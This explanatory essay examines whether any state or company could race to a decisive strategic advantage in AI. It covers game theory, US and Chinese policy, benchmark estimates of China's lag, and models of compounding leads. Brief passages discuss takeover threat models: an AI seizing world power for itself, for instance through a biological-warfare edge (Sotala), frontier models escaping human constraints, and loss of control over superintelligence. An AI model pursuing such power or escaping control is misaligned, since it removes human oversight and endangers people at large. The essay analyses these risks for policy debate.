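# Racing for a decisive lead in advanced AI, and whether rivals can check it

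## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why would anyone race for one?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, whatever they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether one project to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could get far enough ahead of the others to determine the future alone. Researchers, company heads and government advisers have since applied the idea, mostly to the United States and China. Some conclude that their own side must gain such a lead first. Others doubt that anyone can gain one, or expect a race for it to end in war or in the loss of control over the AI.

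Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for the holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, starts an analysis of AI races from this definition. The holder could be a company, a state or an AI system acting on its own. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) explained that the holder might or might not use the advantage to form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

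The advantage also depends on the period and the opposition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may take much more than the power to destroy, since the holder has to be safe from attack afterwards. Several states can already destroy a rival's cities with nuclear weapons, but none of them can dictate to the others.

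### Leads that fall short

A company with the best product has a commercial lead, which can be worth a great deal. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists influence over standards and access to new markets among the rewards of moving first. It cites estimates that put the value of AI as high as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. But selling a product also distributes it to others. Grace noted that all the copies of an AI program together might outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different owners would control different copies.

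A military edge is not enough either. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to achieve its political aims. Iraq is the doubtful example, since the invasion did remove the government. On this reading, advocates of racing have in mind a state that could permanently impose its values on other countries without doing more moral harm than it can accept, which no state has ever been able to do.

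### The technology

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. Training and running a model both take compute (processing power), and the largest projects fill whole data centres with specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leader is the company or country ahead in AI capability, and the laggard is the one behind it.

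Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as skilled people. Definitions vary slightly. Abraham and colleagues require that it can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as their standard. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at almost all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adopts a similar definition but acknowledges that there is no agreed one.

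The possibility of an intelligence explosion connects the two. This is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Each better model speeds up work on the next, and the same feedback loop may extend to chip design and manufacturing. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents help build new AI.

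Reaching AGI first would not by itself give a country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the benefits might go to whichever country spread the technology through its economy, rather than the one that developed it. They regard superintelligence as the clearest case for a decisive military advantage, but only if it brings a sudden leap in military capability. If capability grows gradually, other states can keep up by running their own projects. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

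### How rivals react

When one state pulls ahead, others may build up their own strength or form alliances to offset its power, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Two states that each arm in response to the other are in an arms race, even if neither wants a fight. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Abraham and colleagues explain that this problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. General-purpose AI is a hard case because, according to Katzke and Futerman, its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable.

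A state that expects to fall behind for good could take the harsher option of a preventive attack, striking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in power.

Game theorists reduce choices like these to payoffs. Their best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. Two captured partners in crime each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, even though both would do better if they both stayed silent.

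Many people describe arms races as prisoner's dilemmas. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons to show that this label fits some choices and not others. In the first game, each side decides whether to build bombs. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from its opponent. In the second game, both sides have bombs and must decide whether to fire them, knowing that the other can retaliate, though less strongly if it is hit first. The table gives side A's payoffs in both games; side B's mirror them.

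| Choices | Building bombs (prisoner's dilemma) | Firing them (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| A goes ahead, B holds back | 1 | −2 |
| A holds back, B goes ahead | −2 | −5 |
| Both go ahead | −1 | −4 |

When the choice is whether to build, A gets one point more by building than by holding back, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 1 instead of 0, and if B builds, A gets −1 instead of −2. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −1 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

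When the choice is whether to fire, A still prefers to fire if B does (−4 beats −5). But if B holds back, A prefers to hold back too (0 beats −2). There are now two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and both sides prefer restraint. This is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race.

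Trust therefore affects A's best choice only in the firing game. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. In the firing game, restraint gives A an average of −5(1 − *p*), and attack gives −2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one third. In the building game, restraint is not the better choice at any value of *p*. Katzke and Futerman state as a general rule that in a trust dilemma, a state can choose restraint without being certain that its rival will do the same, and that the confidence it needs falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens.

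Much of the argument over AI is about the payoff in the second row of the table, which a side receives if it goes ahead while its rival holds back. If the winner can dominate safely, that payoff is positive and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If even an unopposed winner runs a serious risk of war, or of losing control of its own AI, the payoff can fall below the payoff from mutual restraint.

### From Bostrom's book to American policy

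Bostrom's case rested largely on how fast AI might improve. According to Grace's summary of his argument, the leading project in past technology races was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI went from human level to far beyond it quickly enough, a lead of that size could give the first project capabilities that no other project came near.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose reply Grace published with her notes, objected that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A larger budget reduces the jump required, though it doesn't affect his point that technologies spread. By the same arithmetic,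 a project that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump, and American companies are now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI news site Transformer.

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argued that a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within a short time, would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. An attacker needs one offensive ability that overpowers the matching defence, plus the means to rebuild afterwards. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in a crucial field such as biological warfare might be enough.

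Sotala had in mind an AI that seizes power for itself, and the argument is weaker when a country holds the advantage. Sotala says nations generally avoid using engineered pandemics as weapons because a plague would threaten them too, a risk that an AI without a body doesn't face. A state would need an attack it could aim, so the small edge that might be enough for a reckless AI may be no use to a government that wants its own population to survive.

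Still, the discussion came to focus on states. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" spread through US policy circles, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. Mateusz dates the argument's public prominence to 2024. That year the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a "decisive economic and military advantage" for whoever leads on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first.

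Few of these advocates used Bostrom's term, and not everyone who talks about winning an AI race has a decisive strategic advantage in mind. When Katzke and Futerman wrote at the end of 2024, the prevailing view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which a government can pursue without expecting to dominate anyone.

### The claims that a race depends on

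To race for a decisive advantage, as opposed to a good position, makes sense only if four things are true:

1. One actor can gain a clear lead in AI.
2. The lead grows, or at least lasts.
3. The lead converts into power over rivals.
4. Rivals cannot stop this in time.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find most of this chain in the writings of people who hold what they call the dominance doctrine. Proponents of the doctrine argue that once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. In their account, the leader then uses its AI for weapons, cyberattacks and industrial production, and finally shuts down all other AI programmes by threat or force.

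Each step has its doubters. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suspect that a large enough lead would be hard to establish. They also cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of human work without upsetting the balance of power between states.

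All four claims also have to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that all four were. But they are not independent. A very fast intelligence explosion would make all four more likely, because it would widen the gap and leave rivals little time to copy the leader, arm against it or attack.

Even if this chain of reasoning is sound, it shows only that someone could win. Anyone who recommends racing must also believe that the winner would stay in control of its AI, which the dominance doctrine takes for granted, and that the winner's rule would be good. Mateusz treats that last belief as a separate thesis, and the claim that racing remains the best policy once rivals have reacted as another. Advocates usually defend the policy and leave the other claims as background assumptions.

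A government might race out of fear, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers every outcome of China doing so as bad as losing control. A government that puts national survival first will choose the smaller risk and build, even though this means accepting a 10 per cent risk to human survival. But the 20 per cent is a guess about what China will do, and it would shrink if each side could be confident that the other was holding back.

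The claim that rivals cannot stop the leader in time is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because the more firmly a rival believes that a lead in AI means domination, the more it will risk to prevent one. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leader to race without a serious danger of war. Its rivals may not understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case they are not racing for it either. The leader may keep its project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or the rivals may believe they can still win, in which case the race is close enough that the leader might lose.

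## Are the United States and China racing, and how far apart are they?

The United States and China are racing for superintelligence only if both are competing for it, and China's leaders may not be, even if Chinese companies compete hard for customers. The size of the gap is a separate question, because a country can race hard from far behind, or stay close behind without racing if its companies make good products.

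### What the two governments say and do

American officials speak openly of a race. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AGI programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States leads China and will continue to lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

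The US government's effort is more modest than a Manhattan Project. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government's main role has been to restrict China's access to advanced chips and, under Trump, to loosen the rules for American companies.

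China's official goals are also ambitious but less specific. In 2017 its State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, a goal it could meet without building AGI. Much of its effort goes into spreading AI through the economy. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that Chinese companies rarely compete to have the best model and prefer to win on price, quantity and speed to market. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

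Beijing's policy on chips supports that view. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, in order to protect China's own chip industry. A government that believed the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead would presumably want as many of these chips as it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition rather than a short race, though fear that Washington would later cut off the supply could also explain it.

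Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, set out a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with AGI as one stage. Wu speaks for a company, not the state, but companies also do most of the racing in the United States. China's government also has a military interest in AI. Segal describes a decade-old policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the People's Liberation Army.

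Chinese officials had already warned of AI-driven threats to security and governance before President Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in autumn 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

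The essay makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have overlooked what superintelligence might mean, but it does not show what they will do. A party that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has reason to hold back, because it could lose control of its own AI, but also reason to fear that the United States will reach superintelligence first.

### Who promoted the race

Some critics think technology companies talked Washington into the race. In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how the industry used the idea of a race with China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Lu set out much of the evidence in Transformer.

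American technology executives began warning about Chinese competition soon after China's 2017 AI plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate, after a scandal over users' data, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund after publishing his prediction of a decisive American advantage, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion,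 much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the arms-race framing brings American AI companies support from their own government and perhaps from others. People also use the framing to argue for opposite policies. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites the Chinese threat as a reason to tighten controls on chips. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind", and he wants to sell it more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology.

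This is good evidence that companies promoted the race and profited from it. It is weaker evidence that they caused American policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and Lu acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. It is not evidence about China's intentions, because the companies' warnings could be both profitable and correct.

People who consider the rivalry real can point to China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese developers release them as part of a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. The Cipher Brief's article describes the same releases as ordinary business, with Alibaba giving its Qwen models away to sell cloud computing and the start-up DeepSeek doing so to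 attract researchers. Both accounts could be true, because a state can subsidise companies that have commercial motives, and it gains influence abroad whatever those motives are.

The measures governments take in response to the rivalry can also intensify it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. This is a security dilemma, and it works the same way whether or not the companies exaggerated the original threat. There is strong evidence that the two countries are competing over technology, markets and military power, but only weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence.

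### How far behind are Chinese models?

The smallest estimate of the gap comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It uses ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers and models are rated much as chess players are. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI says the gap, now 39 points or 2.7 per cent, has "effectively closed". By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

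The US government's testers found a much larger gap. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each question *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

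CAISI then estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fitted all the results. It converted the abilities into a points scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds more than twelve times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

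The gap was much wider on tests with questions that developers could not have seen:

| Test | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Held out | 78% | 44% |
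| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 46% |

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. But test secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 also led on a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform, solving 71 per cent to V4 Pro's roughly 32 per cent. Chinese models may also be weaker at long tasks with many steps.

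CAISI is not a neutral party. Its parent agency, NIST, says that Trump's Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and that CAISI's work is part of an effort to advance American leadership. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Its estimate of an eight-month gap is also close to that of the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag varying between four and 14 months.

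Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 1.5 points a month. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. At 1.5 points a month, that nine-point gap represents about six months of progress. This estimate is imprecise because the margin of error for Qwen3-Max alone runs from 140 to 153.

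In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Officials in Washington had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. Axios captured the reaction there in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world. The Korea Times reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models.

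Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than at coding. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The agencies also gave it 41 weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but hacking matters for military power.

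By autumn, some observers reported that the gap was at a record low, while others reported that it was growing. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench tests, scoring 81.1 against 83.4, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a lag of up to nine months. It cited the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 28 per cent. However, Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

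Most estimates with a stated method put the lag at four to nine months. The Cipher Brief's article puts it at two to three months but gives no method.

### Why the estimates disagree

A percentage gap between test scores has no fixed meaning. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so if the site added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the 2.7 per cent gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent and voters would still prefer the same answers. Ordinary test scores have a ceiling, so an easy test can make a large difference in ability look small. With twelve and a half times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 would beat DeepSeek's model by 43 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, but by fewer than five points on one that DeepSeek's model solves 95 per cent of the time.

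The measured gap depends heavily on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside providers, which can make the models perform worse.

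A lag in months is easier to interpret, but an analyst has to decide which older model the lagging one has matched. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the analyst can pick the nearest model below it, which overstates the lag, pick the nearest one above it, which understates the lag, or draw smooth trend lines through both countries' results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 about eight months before DeepSeek's model appeared, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about five months before, so the measured lag depends on which model the analyst picks. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

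The number of months also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight index points since January 2026, which it put at four months. At the earlier pace of 1.5 points a month, the same gap would have been more than five months. If the leader speeds up, the laggard can fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same. Release dates understate the lag, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the public lag at six to seven months and adds two more for this reason.

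The gap in compute looks far larger than any of these. According to ChinaTalk, leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. But each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so capability grows much more slowly than compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

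That still leaves a lag twice as long as the tests show. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and estimates that it shortens the lag by about six and a half months. By the same calculation, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their compute would. There is little evidence for this estimate, but if it is even roughly right, part of China's capability depends on having a leader to follow. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) accordingly separates what China could build by itself from what it derives from the United States. A country that relies heavily on the leader's models can stay close behind but still find it hard to overtake.

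### Chips, electricity, robots and deployment

Which other leads matter depends on how AI develops. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the side with the most compute is in the best position to start one. If progress is gradual, factories and widespread use of AI may matter more than a few months' lead in models.

The United States is far ahead of China in AI chips on every measure, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. Segal reports that in May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 to one for total AI compute in late 2026 and about 50 to one for new production. China's position is also less secure than its total suggests, because American chips will supply about two thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. American private investment in AI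 is also much larger, reaching $285.9 billion in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, though CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026) cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people expect this to help it win. Qian answers in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of that power and that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips, so it would become a bigger advantage if Chinese factories could make enough of them. Qian is similarly sceptical that talent will help China win. Of 100 Chinese-origin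 AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. However, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent.

China has its clearest lead in robots. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and installs them at nine times the American rate. Today's robots cannot do general-purpose labour, and Stanford HAI notes that they succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. But a country that used advanced AI to design new weapons would still need factories to build them, and China might be able to mass-produce a new design sooner than the United States.

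It is harder to say which country leads in deployment. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them, according to The Cipher Brief's article, and the House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. But American companies have more users and much more revenue. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

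The military value of a lead in AI depends on how quickly the armed forces can put a model to use. According to The Cipher Brief's article, the American military can take more than a year to certify a model, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. The article gives no comparable figure for the Chinese military, so it is unclear which side this delay favours.

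## Could a small lead grow into a large one?

By most tests, the United States is four to nine months ahead of China. A lead of that size would not be enough to dominate anyone, but people who expect a decisive advantage think the lead would grow.

### How a lead feeds on itself

A company whose model is slightly better than its rivals' could use it to write code, plan experiments and look for better training methods. Its next model would then arrive sooner and speed up work on the one after that. How quickly rivals fell behind would depend on the difference in research speed. If the leader did research twice as fast as a rival, its lead would grow each month by the amount of work the rival does in a month.

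Revenue adds a second loop, because a better model earns more money, which pays for more chips and higher salaries that help produce the next model. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year.

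The same figures suggest that this loop doesn't always protect the leader. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, fast enough for Anthropic to take over most of the total. Customers pay for the model they want now, which may not come from last year's leader.

### What slows the leader down

Good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling an AI's efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the one after that comes sooner still. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and progress slows even though AI is doing the work.

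One test suggests how hard it can be to improve something people have already worked on heavily. In July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, had six models try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and the models started from a record set in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model could spend up to $10,000, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain. Stronger models have come out since the test.

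Experiments are another limit. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would at most double the project's speed, unless it also chose better experiments and needed fewer of them.

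More chips would help, but they arrive slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, leaving little more than half for training and experiments. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which Epoch AI's Josh You considers unrealistic. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A leader whose research suddenly sped up would therefore have to rely for a year or more on the chips it already had or had on order.

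Finally, followers also use AI for research. They have their own models and can often pay to use the leader's, so a leader that sells its best model speeds up its rivals' research along with its own. Its advantage then comes from the models it keeps private, as long as nobody steals or distils them.

### What a three-month lead could be worth

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that it was improving about sixfold a year. At that pace, three months of progress multiplies efficiency by 6^0.25, or about 1.6. A company three months ahead can therefore match its rival's results with a little under two thirds of the compute, which is useful but hardly decisive.

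Now suppose that the leader develops AI that makes its research ten times faster, and that the follower, still working at the old pace, needs another three months to reach the same point. In those three months the leader does research that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, which multiplies its efficiency by 6^2.5, or about 88.

The result changes a great deal if the follower also speeds up. If its research runs at *k* times its earlier speed during those three months, it ends up 3 + 3(10 − *k*) months behind, measured in progress at the old pace.

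| Follower's research speed | Months behind, at the old pace | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 | 88 times |
| 2 times faster | 27 | 56 times |
| 5 times faster | 18 | 15 times |
| 10 times faster | 3 | 1.6 times |

If both sides run ten times faster from the start, the original gap in efficiency remains, but the follower needs only about nine days to reach the leader's current level. If the follower gets the same speedup three months after the leader, the gap widens until the leader is 88 times as efficient. The follower is still three months behind, as it was at the start, but the gap is larger because both sides now make far more progress in three months.

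An 88-fold advantage would outweigh the roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute that American companies have over Chinese ones. But the calculation probably exaggerates what a leader could achieve. The sixfold rate describes a period in which companies were also adding researchers and chips, and a leader that did 30 months of research in three would get only three months' worth of new chips. It would also use up two and a half years' worth of the easier ideas. With a twofold speed-up, which is closer to what METR has measured, three months would bring six months of progress at the old rate, and the advantage would be about 2.4-fold.

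### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma's report for RAND puts these loops into a mathematical model of two rival economies to study when a temporary lead becomes a decisive economic advantage. The leader has such an advantage when its income grows too fast for the follower to catch up. This idea is narrower than Bostrom's, since a much richer country may still be unable to coerce a poorer one.

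The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower, measured in logarithms: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware. Three forces counteract these loops: knowledge spreads, markets fill up, and the follower builds its own hardware.

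When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations determine what happens to the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* − *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. If *a* and *b* are positive, the follower catches up when *ab* is greater than βρ, and the gaps widen when βρ is greater. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.15 a year, which makes *ab* 0.0225. Each gap by itself would then halve in about four and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.2, βρ is 0.04 and the gaps widen, though at first by only about 5 per cent a year.

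A hardware shortage changes the loop, but the leader may still pull away. It can expand its use of AI only as fast as it adds chips and data centres, though its higher income lets it add more of them. Let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself and μ the strength of the link from income to hardware. If investment responds quickly to profits, the leader can pull away once βμ exceeds *a*(*c* − μ). With *a* at 0.15, *c* at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, this happens when β is above 0.45.

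The gaps can also widen because *a* is negative, so that a lead in technology increases itself. This is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

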